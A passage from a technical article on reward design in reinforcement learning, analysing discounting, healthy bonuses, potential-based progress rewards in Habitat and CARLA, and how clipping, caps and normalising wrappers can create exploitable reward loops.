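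The total reward measures distance only if the reward is proportional to speed. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.ant*, the movement reward rises with speed up to a target and then stays constant. A robot that alternates between twice the target speed and standing still gets half as much from this term as one that moves steadily at the target speed, although both cover the same distance.

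### Why learning agents swam badly

Swimmer, another MuJoCo task, allows a fast start that hurts later progress. The robot is a flat chain of three sticks in a liquid, with motors at the two joints, and its score is the sum of its forward speed over 1,000 steps. For years, papers reported that evolutionary methods, which judge a policy only by its total score, easily passed 300, with a best result of 362. Deep reinforcement learning barely reached 100 and often got stuck at about 40. Researchers often used Swimmer to compare the two approaches, which made reinforcement learning look weak.

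Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, traced the gap to the discount factor. They compared the speed over time of three typical behaviours. The best one wriggles like a snake and keeps moving. The other two are faster at first but much slower afterwards, and one of them folds the body into a U shape and can't generate any more speed. At γ = 0.99, the last of 1,000 steps has a weight of about 0.00004. When they added up the discounted speeds, throwing the tail forward and then staying stuck scored higher than wriggling at γ = 0.99, but lower at γ = 0.99999. The learning algorithms had found the best behaviour for the discounted objective they were given, but the papers scored them on undiscounted reward.

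With discounting, 40 points earned early can be worth more than 360 earned slowly. If the robot collects its 40 points evenly over the first ten steps, their discounted total is about 38 at γ = 0.99. A snake that earns 0.36 on every step collects 360 points over 1,000 steps, but their discounted total is only about 36.

Franceschetti and colleagues then trained four standard algorithms (TRPO, TD3, SAC and TQC) with γ = 0.9999, which leaves the last step with 90% of its weight. All four passed 300, although two were somewhat unstable. The low scores at smaller discount factors come from other papers, not from matching runs with only γ changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate γ's effect on training. The discounted sums are more direct evidence because they show that the stuck behaviour was the better one at γ = 0.99.

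The choice of measuring point also contributed. Swimmer's speed is measured at the joint nearest the front, which the robot can push forward by throwing its tail. Franceschetti and colleagues mention another fix, which Wang and Ba had used in 2019, of measuring speed at the tip of the head, where the trick has little effect. The measuring point matters because discounting can make a single early lurch worth as much as a long swim. Without discounting it would hardly matter, since over a whole episode no part of the body can get further ahead of the rest than the length of the body.

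A designer can't always solve the problem by setting γ to 1. *Steering undulatory micro-swimmers in a fluid flow through reinforcement learning* (2023) uses the same kind of reward but no time limit. It points out that the summed displacement of a successful swimmer then grows without bound, so the learner needs a discount factor, and the choice of factor can strongly affect the learned policy. It adds that discounting can cause further trouble when the agent sees only part of the state, as these swimmers do.

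Short horizons remain a common default. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper* combines episodes of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99. This is less harmful for Hopper than for Swimmer, because a hop that leads to a fall ends the episode and stops a second source of reward.

### The bonus for staying healthy

That second source is the healthy bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the robot's body is within certain limits. Gymnasium's *Walker2D* requires a height of 0.8 to 2 metres and a lean of at most 1 radian. Ant only has to keep its body between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground. HalfCheetah can't end an episode by falling and is the only one of the five without this bonus.

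The bonus for staying up counters an incentive to fall over that comes from the control cost, which is the sum of a robot's squared actions multiplied by a weight. For Ant the weight is 0.5, so an untrained Ant that picks its eight actions uniformly between −1 and 1 loses 1.33 points per step on average. Without the bonus, it would do better to fall over at once, because that would end the losses. With a bonus of 1 per step, random actions still lose 0.33 on average, but an Ant that doesn't move gains 1.

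The drawback is that the bonus is a level reward, so it adds up for as long as the robot stands, whether it moves or not. The next table compares the rewards for standing still and for moving at 1 metre per second, ignoring control costs and other posture terms. The last column shows how long the moving robot has to stay up to match the total reward of one that stands still for 1,000 steps.

| Robot | Bonus per step | Standing still | Moving at 1 m/s | Steps needed to match |
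|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d, Ant | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,000 | 6,250 | 800 |
| Ant in Isaac Gym | 0.5 | 500 | 1,500 | 333 |
| Humanoid in Isaac Gym | 2 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 667 |

The extreme case is Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, which with default settings would have to run at 4 metres per second for its forward reward to equal the bonus. A Humanoid that has just learned to walk at 1 metre per second, but falls after 12 seconds, scores no more than one that stands still for the whole episode. The bonus matters less for a fast runner. An Ant moving at 5 metres per second earns 6 points per step, so it takes 167 steps to match what a standing Ant earns in a whole episode.

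Discounting makes the risk more attractive, as it does in BipedalWalker. At γ = 0.99, a Humanoid that stands still for ever gets a discounted return of 500. Walking at 1 metre per second gives a higher return if the robot stays up for just over 160 steps, or 2.4 seconds, because the bonuses it loses by falling are heavily discounted.

These figures show that standing still can be a sensible choice for a clumsy robot, but they don't show that trained robots settle for it. The Farama Foundation considers even the hardest MuJoCo tasks solvable by current algorithms such as TD3 and SAC, so learners evidently get past this stage. The details of the bonus can still affect how quickly they do. Before version 5, the code gave the bonus even on unhealthy steps, including the one on which the robot fell. According to the Farama Foundation, learning became faster once version 5 limited the bonus to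 healthy steps.

A designer could instead include health in the potential, with a value of 1 for a robot that is up and 0 for one that has fallen. Standing would then earn nothing, and a fall would subtract 1 point once. BipedalWalker's −100 penalty for falling works the same way on a much larger scale, and a motionless robot scores 0 instead of several thousand. But the penalty also discourages walking in a robot that falls whenever it tries, since the robot scores higher by standing still.

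Posture can also be rewarded as a level or as a change. Isaac Gym rewards an upright body on every step, while BipedalWalker rewards only the change in tilt. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that putting posture and similar terms in potential form barely sped up a humanoid robot's learning but made the terms easier to tune, because the results depended less on their exact weights.

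## Which quantity to subtract in navigation and driving

A running robot only has to get further along one axis, so its potential is easy to choose. An agent navigating a building or a town can measure its distance to the goal in several ways. Differences in any function of the state telescope, so a potential's differences can sum to zero around every closed loop and still reward the agent for moving the wrong way.

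### A wall between the agent and the goal

On this small map, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall. The agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right.

```
S # G
. # .
. # .
. . .
```

The shortest route takes eight steps, down the left column, through the gap at the bottom and up the right column. The table gives the progress difference for each step, measured first by the straight-line distance to the goal and then by the length of the shortest path around the wall.

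| Step | Straight-line distance afterwards | Reward, straight line | Reward, shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, down | 2.24 | −0.24 | +1 |
| 2, down | 2.83 | −0.59 | +1 |
| 3, down | 3.61 | −0.78 | +1 |
| 4, right | 3.16 | +0.44 | +1 |
| 5, right | 3.00 | +0.16 | +1 |
| 6, up | 2.00 | +1 | +1 |
| 7, up | 1.00 | +1 | +1 |
| 8, up | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 | 8 |

With the straight-line distance, the agent loses 1.61 points on its first three steps, all of them correct, and does not recover them until the sixth. It can also recover those points by returning to the start from the bottom of the left column, so the reward encourages it to turn back.

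Finishing still gives the highest total on this map, but it may not with a longer wall and a discount factor. If the wall has 15 cells instead of three and γ is 0.99, the straight-line differences along the whole detour add up to −0.25 after discounting, so an agent with no other reward does better by staying at the start. The shortest-path differences add up to 27.5 on the same route. Exact shaping would leave the best policy unchanged under either distance, but the straight-line version would still give an untrained agent misleading rewards at the wall. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids with lava, agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential.

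The 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell could use a simple grid distance because its grids had no walls, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out. On a grid with walls, a program can work outwards from the goal, numbering each cell by its distance. This takes one pass, but it needs a map.

Without a map, the program can use experience to estimate the distance to the goal. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, propose measuring this distance by the number of actions the agent still needs. They train a network on episodes from an agent that acts at random. The network predicts 0.99 to the power of the number of steps left before the goal, looking up to 64 steps ahead, and this prediction serves as the potential in exact shaping. Because the data come from random behaviour, the prediction reflects how soon an agent acting at random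 reaches the goal, not the length of the best route.

Another way to permit detours is to stop penalizing movement away from the goal. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this for a robot arm that has to reach around pillars, by rewarding reductions in straight-line distance to the goal and ignoring increases. The arm also receives the negative of its distance as a reward at every step, so detours are still penalized. But when increases are ignored, the progress rewards no longer cancel over a loop, so the arm can collect them by moving in loops.

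### Habitat's reward for finding a point indoors

Habitat is a simulator in which agents move through 3D models of buildings. In its PointNav task, the agent receives the coordinates of a goal and has to get there without a map. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal. *Habitat* (2019), the paper that introduced the simulator, trains agents with this reward:

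```
reward = old_distance - new_distance - 0.01
if goal_reached:   reward = reward + 10
```

The distance is the length in metres of the shortest path around obstacles. A step forward along that path earns a reward of 0.24, and a turn earns −0.01. Routes are between 1 and 30 metres long, so progress earns about 1 point on the shortest route and 30 on the longest, compared with 10 for success.

Straight-line distance would be a poor guide in these buildings. A hand-coded agent that always turned towards the goal and moved forward succeeded in 23% of test episodes in one set of buildings and 12% in the other. The designers had removed many easy episodes by discarding most routes whose shortest path was less than 1.1 times the straight-line distance. That ratio is 4 on the small map above.

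The penalty for wasted effort is small. An agent that turns round, walks 5 metres the wrong way, turns again and walks back gets a total of zero for progress and loses 0.76 points for its 40 forward steps and 36 turns. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) penalizes waste more heavily in the second half of training. It multiplies a success reward of 2.5 by the shortest path length divided by the length walked, so an agent that walks twice as far as necessary loses 1.25 points.

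Two experiments suggest that agents need the progress term mainly early in training. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) gives a reward of 2.5 for success and −0.0001 per step, and its agents failed completely when trained without the progress term. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) removes the term later in training, once the agent has learned that reaching the goal brings a large reward, and the agent still goes to the goal.

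Position alone is not always enough. In *Think before Go* (2026), the agent has to match both the place and the viewing direction of a photograph, so its reward includes the reduction in the angle between its view and the goal's, but only within 1 metre of the goal. The rewards no longer telescope under this condition, because the agent can turn the right way inside the circle, walk out, turn away without penalty, walk back in and earn the same reward again. The paper reports short-range oscillation and backtracking, but not this particular loop. A designer could prevent this loop by treating every position outside the circle as facing directly away, so that walking out cancels the reward for turning.

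### CARLA's five differences

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained a car to reach destinations in a simulated town with a reward made up entirely of differences. For a car that starts at rest in its own lane, each term leaves the following in the undiscounted total:

| Quantity | Reward for a change | Left at the end of the episode |
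|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | +1 per metre closer | Metres gained |
| Speed | +0.05 per km/h faster | 0.05 × final speed |
| Collision damage | −0.00002 per unit | 0.00002 × all damage, subtracted |
| Overlap with the pavement | −2 if the whole car moves onto it | 2 × final overlap, subtracted |
| Overlap with the opposite lane | −2 if the whole car moves into it | 2 × final overlap, subtracted |

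The paper's main text lists speed, damage and overlap as if the reward used their current values, but the formula in the supplement shows that the reward uses the changes in these values.

Rewarding the change in distance works well here for the same reasons as in Habitat. Rewarding the change in speed does little harm. A car that brakes from 60 km/h to a stop for a pedestrian loses 3 points and regains them when it speeds up again, whereas a reward for speed at every step would make the car miss out on reward for every second it waited. The only oddity is that a car scores 3 points more if it reaches the goal at 60 km/h than if it stops there.

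The overlap terms are the weak part of the reward because they only slightly penalise driving on the pavement. Suppose a car drives along the pavement for ten seconds at 10 metres per second. It loses 2 points when it mounts the pavement, earns 100 for progress and gets the 2 points back when it leaves. The total is 100, the same as on the road. Discounting adds a small penalty. With ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, the 2 points it gets back are worth only 0.73 at the moment it mounts the pavement, so the net penalty is 1.27 points.

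Dosovitskiy and colleagues evaluated the trained car by a different standard, limiting each recorded violation to two seconds, so ten seconds on the pavement counted as five violations. In the training town with traffic, the car committed a pavement violation every 0.75 km and an opposite-lane violation every 0.18 km. A car trained to imitate human drivers committed them every 12.9 km and 33.4 km, respectively. This is weak evidence against the overlap terms, because the reinforcement-learning car was also much worse at avoiding stationary objects, even though the reward never reverses the penalty for damage from hitting them.

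Damage is different because the simulator accumulates it. The total never goes down, so subtracting the previous total from the current one penalizes each new impact separately. This suits collisions, but the weight may be far too small. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, assume that damage runs from 0 to 1. A total wreck would then cancel out the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. Dosovitskiy and colleagues state no such range, and they mention a "large negative reward" for hitting pedestrians, so the scale may be much larger. For example, if damage were measured as momentum in kilogram-metres per second, a 1,500-kilogram car stopped by a crash at 60 km/h would lose half a point.

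### What the agent should get back

These terms suggest that a quantity belongs in Φ if the agent ought to get its points back when the quantity returns to its old value. Distance to the goal and leg contact in LunarLander both belong there. Anything that should lower the agent's score each time it happens, such as energy use, elapsed time or a collision, needs a penalty that later steps do not reverse.

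*CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (2020) has a good candidate for Φ. It divides the distance to a target lane into ten segments and gives 0.1 for each segment the car moves closer and −0.1 for each segment it moves away, so swerving towards the lane and back earns nothing in total.

Time on the pavement needs a penalty at every step. In CARLA's reward, subtracting 0.2 times the overlap at every step would take 2 points per second from a car that is completely on the pavement, or 20 for the ten-second trip. Knox and colleagues describe a driving system called CIRL that subtracts 100 at every step on which the car overlaps the pavement. At 60 km/h the car gains 600 points per second for speed and loses 1,000 for the overlap, so the reward strongly favours leaving the pavement.

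Other reward designs penalise specific events and behaviours directly. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which also uses CARLA, subtracts 0.1 for every step, another 10 for each step above 8 metres per second, and 200 for a collision. *IndoorSim-to-OutdoorReal* (2023) trains a walking robot with a shortest-path progress term and penalties of 0.002 per step, 0.003 for a collision and 0.3 for moving backwards. The penalty for moving backwards is much larger than the one for collisions because moving backwards often caused collisions.

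A reward term computed by subtraction can still be a permanent penalty. *Think before Go* discourages wandering by subtracting the increase in total path length and the increase in a count of recent backtracking. Both totals can only rise, so the agent never regains the lost reward.

Exact shaping is the exception, because setting Φ to zero at the end of an episode cancels even the penalty for accumulated damage. A collision penalty, like the penalty for stepping into lava, therefore has to be part of the task reward.

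### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They judged that 13 included shaping rewards, which encourage a way of driving (such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes) rather than measure its outcome. Two more were arguable, and four had none. They studied ten of the papers closely, including eight of the 13 with shaping. None of those eight separated the shaping reward from the task reward or discussed policy invariance. Two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, Jaritz and colleagues' paper on a racing game, reported that its cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

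*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, finds that deviation from the lane centre is still among the most common reward terms, along with collisions and speed. The review classifies terms by purpose and by how often they give a signal, so its counts do not show how many of the rewards preserve the best policy.

Knox and colleagues also compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could estimate both undiscounted totals, the crash scored higher under seven. For CARLA's original reward on a 1 km route, they calculate 501 for the crash, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving. Of the seven, only CARLA's is built from differences, but all seven reward speed or distance in some form, and the car keeps the reward it collected before the crash. The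 two rewards under which the parked car scored higher have no term for speed or progress.

Even those two rewards were lenient. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Under the stricter reward, driving was still better with a collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. CARLA's reward gives 1 point per metre, or 1,000 per kilometre, so the collision penalty would have to be about 2 million points for driving to break even with staying parked at the drunk teenager's crash rate.

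Such a large penalty may teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

Knox and colleagues also question whether progress should count equally along the whole route. They consider rewarding the share of the route completed since the last step. This reward is meant to add up to 1 over a full trip, but the printed formula subtracts in the wrong order and would give −1. With the intended formula, a service that always drops its passengers off halfway averages 0.5 per trip, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before departure. They would much rather use the second.

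The changes in any function of the state add up to its final value minus its starting value, so the designer can choose a nonlinear function. Squaring the completed share lowers the halfway service's average to 0.25 and leaves the service that cancels half its trips at 0.5. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off is usually worth least when it is far from both the start and the destination. A potential that followed this value would dip mid-route and penalize the first part of every correct trip, as the straight-line distance did at the wall. Adding a bonus of 1 for arriving to the unsquared share avoids the dip. It raises the average of the service that cancels half its trips to 1 and leaves the halfway service at 0.5.

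## Clipping and capping the difference

Even a well-chosen potential can produce an occasional huge reward. If a physics error throws Gymnasium's Ant ten metres forward in one step, the robot gets 200 points instead of the usual one or two. Large values make neural networks harder to train. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that doubling the numbers a network must predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers.

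Designers therefore often limit the size of rewards. They can bound the potential before subtracting, clip each difference, cap the total for an episode, or rescale rewards in a wrapper (code between the environment and the learner). Rewards around a closed loop still cancel if the potential is bounded, but the other three methods can break this cancellation.

### A slow climb and a fast fall

Suppose an agent can climb from a potential of 0 to 10 in ten equal steps and fall back to 0 in one. The plain difference gives +10 for the climb and −10 for the fall. If the code clips each difference to between −1 and 1, the climb still gives +10 but the fall gives only −1, so the agent gains a net reward of 9 each time it repeats the loop.

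In an episode of 1,000 steps, the agent can fall 90 times and finish with 820 points, compared with 10 for climbing once and staying at the top. With γ = 0.99, climbing and falling forever gives a discounted return of 82.7, and climbing once gives 9.6. If the agent can step from the top into a goal, the goal reward must exceed about 81 for finishing to be better than falling.

The table compares this loop with the opposite case, a rise of ten units in one step followed by a slow descent. The squashing function, tanh, maps large positive values close to 1 and large negative values close to −1.

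| Limit | Slow climb, fast fall | Fast rise, slow descent |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10 − 10 = 0 | +10 − 10 = 0 |
| Potential bounded at 5 | +5 − 5 = 0 | +5 − 5 = 0 |
| Each difference clipped to ±1 | +10 − 1 = +9 | +1 − 10 = −9 |
| No more rewards once the total reaches 5 | +5 on the first loop, then 0 | +5 on the first loop, then 0 |
| Each difference squashed with tanh | +7.6 − 1.0 = +6.6 | +1.0 − 7.6 = −6.6 |
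| Every difference divided by 10 | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 − 1 = 0 |

With a bounded potential, the agent gets 1 point for each of the first five steps up and nothing for the next five, and the fall subtracts 5. The bounded potential is still a function of the state, so the 1999 theorem applies to it. However, the agent gets no guidance between 5 and 10.

Clipping can also discourage good behaviour. Suppose an agent can go up a building by stairs in ten time steps or by lift in one. If the reward is capped at 1 point per time step, taking the stairs earns 10 points and taking the lift earns 1, so the reward favours the slower route.

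If one loop has a negative total reward, there may also be a loop with a positive total. Clipping limits gains and losses equally, unlike a one-sided reward, which ignores every loss. So if the agent can reverse every move, going round the loop the other way flips the sign of the total. For example, taking the lift up and the stairs down loses 9 points, so taking the stairs up and the lift down gains 9.

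### When clipping changes nothing

Clipping has no effect if no single step can change the potential by more than the limit. In the corridor, no move changes Φ by more than 1, so a limit of 1 has no effect. In Habitat, a forward step of 0.25 metres cannot change the shortest path's length by more than 0.25 metres, so any limit of at least 0.25 has no effect.

AllenAct, a library for training simulated household robots, uses this fact to test for errors. It limits the size of the progress reward to the distance the agent actually moved in that step. The limit applies only when the measured shortest-path distance changes by more than the agent moved, which happens only if the simulator has measured the shortest path incorrectly.

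Suppose an error adds 3 metres to the measured distance while the agent turns on the spot, and disappears when the agent next moves 0.25 metres towards the goal. The raw differences are −3 and +3.25. AllenAct's limit changes them to 0 and +0.25, the same as if there had been no error. But if the error appears on the forward step and disappears on the turn, the raw differences are −2.75 and +3, and the limited ones are −0.25 and 0. The agent loses 0.25 for a correct step. The limit prevents large swings, but in this case it makes the total wrong.

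A limit as large as the potential's whole range is also safe. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards language-model agents for changes in a progress score between 0 and 1. It notes that a limit of 1 leaves every difference unchanged, so the undiscounted rewards add up to a constant times the final score. Most of the paper's runs use a limit of 0.3 instead, and it does not claim policy invariance for that version.

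One of the paper's examples shows how the smaller limit can let an agent gain reward by repeating a loop. The agent shops for a lotion, and its score has four equal parts for product type, size, scent and price. If it picks a body wash by mistake, it loses credit for the type. Size and scent depend on the type, so with one of the paper's settings they count for 37% of their usual value. The score falls from 1 to 0.43, but the limit reduces the penalty from 0.57 to 0.3.

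If the agent corrects the mistake and confirms the right product in one step, it gets the 0.3 back and the rewards over the loop sum to zero. But under the scoring rules, it can also remove the mistake first and confirm the right product one step later. The score then rises to 0.75 and then to 1, which gives rewards of 0.3 and 0.25. Making a mistake and repairing it in two steps therefore earns a net reward of 0.25, before discounting and any scaling.

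This loop may do little harm in practice, since an episode allows only 15 actions. In one run with a limit of 0.3, Chen and colleagues' agent completed 70.6% of the shopping tasks after 150 training steps, compared with 65.6% for an agent trained without the progress reward. By step 200, the two agents had the same completion rate. The agent still learned with clipping, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping.

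To check whether a limit matters, a designer can log how much it removes from gains and how much from losses. Around any closed loop, the net undiscounted reward equals the losses removed minus the gains removed. If both amounts stay at zero, the limit has not changed any reward the agent has received so far.

### Mario's position and the ±15 limit

gym-super-mario-bros' *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, which turns the Nintendo game into a training environment, rewards the change in Mario's horizontal position at each step. It also subtracts a penalty for each tick of the game clock and 15 points for dying, and clips the sum to between −15 and 15. The documentation writes the clock penalty as the reading before the step minus the reading after it. Since the clock counts down, that would be positive, but the documentation also states that a tick gives a negative value.

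Mario normally moves only a few pixels per step, so the limit does not affect ordinary running, but it matters when the game itself moves him. Some castle stages send the player back to an earlier point for taking the wrong path. Suppose Mario runs 1,000 pixels and the game then moves him back 1,000 in one step. The two changes would cancel without clipping, but with it he gains 1,000 points for running and loses at most 15 for being moved back. He therefore nets at least 985 points per lap, minus the clock penalty, and the game clock limits the number of laps. These figures come from the documented formula, not from observing an agent.

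MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario*, another version of the game, returns separate values for movement, time, death, coins and enemies, and specifies no upper or lower limit for movement.

### Atari scores

In Atari games, the score serves as the potential. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard reward as the increase in score at each frame, so without discounting the rewards add up to the final score. DQN, the 2015 system by Mnih and colleagues, learned many of these games with one set of settings. It clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 because the size of scores varies greatly from game to game.

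As van Hasselt and colleagues explain, an agent trained on clipped rewards tries to score as often as possible rather than to get the highest score. Clipping makes no difference in Pong, because every point is already worth 1 or −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, but the agent gets a reward of 1 for either. The score in most of these games never falls, so the agent can't profit by repeatedly losing and regaining points. Two routes to the same score can still earn different total rewards, since sixteen gains of 100 points earn sixteen times as much reward as one gain of 1,600.

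Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art to replace clipping. It rescales the values the network is trained to predict so that they have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1. Whenever this scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same in the original units. If the scale doubles, for example, Pop-Art halves the last layer's weights. The rewards keep their full size, so the differences still add up to the final score.

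The researchers could not simply turn clipping off, because the updates would then vary too much in size for any single learning rate to suit them. Across 95% of the 57 games they tested, the typical update size varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping, almost 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with Pop-Art.

The agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and human play 100%, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points, but the average was 34. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a valuable mothership quickly and move on to the next level, but the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved, scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to γ = 0.99, which makes both agents consider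 rewards only about a dozen seconds ahead.

Later work did not settle on one replacement for clipping. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. The agent's median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. A comparable agent without Pop-Art reached barely 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped rewards.

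According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards was to squash the agent's value estimates. The learner reverses the squashing before it adds the next reward, so the reward keeps its full size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) still found that clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the other methods it compared, and explains that counting rewards regardless of size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

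That explanation is a reason not to copy the ±1 limit into tasks where progress can be lost or where rewards differ in importance. In LunarLander, for example, the limit would reduce both the landing bonus and the crash penalty from 100 points to 1.

### Capping the total for an episode

A designer may want to limit the total progress reward so that it never exceeds the reward for success. If the differences telescope, bounding the potential already does this, as in Hu and colleagues' reward, which gives at most 0.25 for progress.

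A separate cap can cause new problems. Suppose the code stops all progress rewards, positive and negative, once the total reaches 5. An agent that has climbed five units can then fall back without losing anything, so finishing at the bottom scores as much as finishing at the top. The agent can do this only once per episode, which limits the damage. If the code also clips each difference, a cap of 50 would stop the climb-and-fall agent's rewards during its sixth climb.

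Capping only the gains has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent can earn at most 10 points for gains in an episode but loses points for every fall. It earns 10 points by climbing, loses 10 by falling, and gets nothing for climbing again. It can only lose points from a second climb, so after one fall the progress reward favors staying at the bottom.

The code can cap the total without these problems by keeping a running sum of the raw differences, limiting that sum to 5, and rewarding changes in the limited sum. The running sum equals the current potential minus the starting potential, so this is the same as capping the potential at 5 above its starting value. Rewarding only new highs in potential also limits the total, but it requires storing the highest potential so far.

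The two faulty caps depend on how much reward the agent has already received. If the agent cannot observe that total, the same action can give different rewards in situations that look the same to it.

### Wrappers that rescale rewards

The VecNormalize wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of learning algorithms, keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards in each episode and tracks the standard deviation of that sum. It divides each reward by this standard deviation and, by default, clips the result to between −10 and 10.

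Dividing every reward by the same constant preserves the cancellation, because it is the same as dividing the potential by that constant. But the standard deviation changes during training. If it doubles between a gain of ten units and an equal loss, the loss counts half as much as the gain. This is mainly a risk early in training, because after a million steps a few more hardly change the running estimate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar train their agents with VecNormalize and note that its rescaling makes the equivalence between shaping and shifted value estimates only approximate in their experiments.

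Gymnasium has a similar wrapper, NormalizeReward, which does not clip. Its documentation warns that the scaling will be wrong if the wrapper was just created or the policy has recently changed. A designer can freeze the wrapper's statistics after a warm-up period, which makes the scale constant and restores the cancellation.

VecNormalize's limit of 10 rarely affects frequent changes in progress, because these also increase the standard deviation. For the climb-and-fall loop, the standard deviation is about 3.2, so the fall of 10 becomes about −3.2, well within the limit.

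Rare rewards are more likely to exceed the limit. Suppose the only reward is 1 on the last step of every 400-step episode. The standard deviation is then about 0.05, so the wrapper scales the reward to 20 and clips it to 10. At that scale, any success reward above 0.5 also becomes 10, which would remove most of a bonus for finishing quickly. If successes come more often than about once in 100 steps, their scaled rewards stay below the limit. Because the wrapper clips the sum of the task reward and the shaping reward, it can reduce a rare success reward while leaving the progress rewards unclipped.

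None of these wrappers subtracts the average reward. According to lagom, another library with a reward-scaling wrapper, subtracting it would change the shape of the reward and might make the agent perform worse. If the average is −0.1 per step, subtracting it adds 0.1 to every step's reward. An 11-step loop whose rewards should total zero would then give 1.1, and the agent would also get a positive reward for standing still.

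### Limiting rewards without creating loops

Clipping works well for a brief error that the agent did not cause. If a faulty reading raises the potential by 1,000 for one step, it adds +1,000 and then −1,000 to the raw rewards. If the true potential is not changing, clipping reduces these to +1 and −1, which still cancel and disrupt the network's training much less. A good alternative should also prevent such extreme values, without letting the agent gain reward from real losses of progress.

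The simplest option is to bound the potential. The designer can also apply a smooth function such as tanh to the potential instead of to the differences. The agent then still gets some reward for progress however high the potential already is, and no single difference can exceed the width of the function's range.

Alternatively, the designer can divide every reward by the largest change that one step can cause. In the climb-and-fall example, dividing by 10 gives 0.1 for each step up and −1 for the fall, so every reward is within ±1 and the rewards around the loop still sum to zero. But ordinary progress rewards become small, which may slow learning unless the learner also rescales its targets, as Pop-Art does. The constant is also hard to choose when the largest jumps come from unpredictable simulator errors.

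If the reward has to stay within fixed limits at every step, the code can carry the clipped remainder forward:

```
change = current - previous + owed
reward = clip(change, -1, 1)
owed   = change - reward
```

The variable `owed` starts at zero in each episode. After a fall of ten units, the agent loses 1 point immediately and still owes 9. If it then climbs back one unit per step, its next ten rewards are four of −1, one of 0 and five of +1. Including the first −1, the rewards for the whole loop add up to zero.

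When clipping carries part of a penalty over to later steps, the episode may end before all of it has been applied. The code therefore has to add the whole remainder to the last reward, even if this exceeds the limit. The agent should also be able to observe the remaining penalty, since it affects future rewards.

To make up for discounting, the code can divide the remainder by γ at each step. But with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1, a remainder of more than 100 grows faster than the agent can receive it. Even without this division, carrying the remainder forward spreads out a simulator error without removing it. If a false jump of 1,000 never reverses, the agent eventually receives all of it.

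## Paying gains and losses at different rates

Clipping treats gains and losses of the same size alike, but some designers deliberately treat them differently. They may reward steps forward and ignore steps back to encourage exploration, or penalize a loss twice as heavily as they reward an equal gain to discourage accidents. In either case, the rewards for a step forward and an equal step back no longer cancel out.

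### A progress difference plus a bonus for moving

Suppose the agent gets α points for each unit of potential it gains and loses β points for each unit it gives up. With ΔΦ for the change in potential, Φ(new state) − Φ(old state), the reward is:

```
F  =  α × max(0, ΔΦ)  −  β × max(0, −ΔΦ)
```

The gain, max(0, ΔΦ), equals half of |ΔΦ| + ΔΦ, and the loss, max(0, −ΔΦ), equals half of |ΔΦ| − ΔΦ. Substituting both gives:

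```
F  =  (α + β)/2 × ΔΦ   +   (α − β)/2 × |ΔΦ|
```

The first term is an ordinary progress difference with a new weight. The second depends on how far the potential moved, but not on the direction. Without discounting, the first term sums to zero around a closed loop, so the loop earns (α − β)/2 times the sum of |ΔΦ| over its steps.

With γ = 1, α = 1 and no other reward, the three corridor agents get these totals:

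| Behaviour | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Waits in cell 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Paces between cells 4 and 5 | 4 | 15.5 | 27 | −19 |

The first two agents never retreat, so β does not affect them. The pacing agent retreats 23 times, and at β = 0 it earns three times as much as the walker. An agent that paces for 40 steps and then walks to the goal earns even more, 29.

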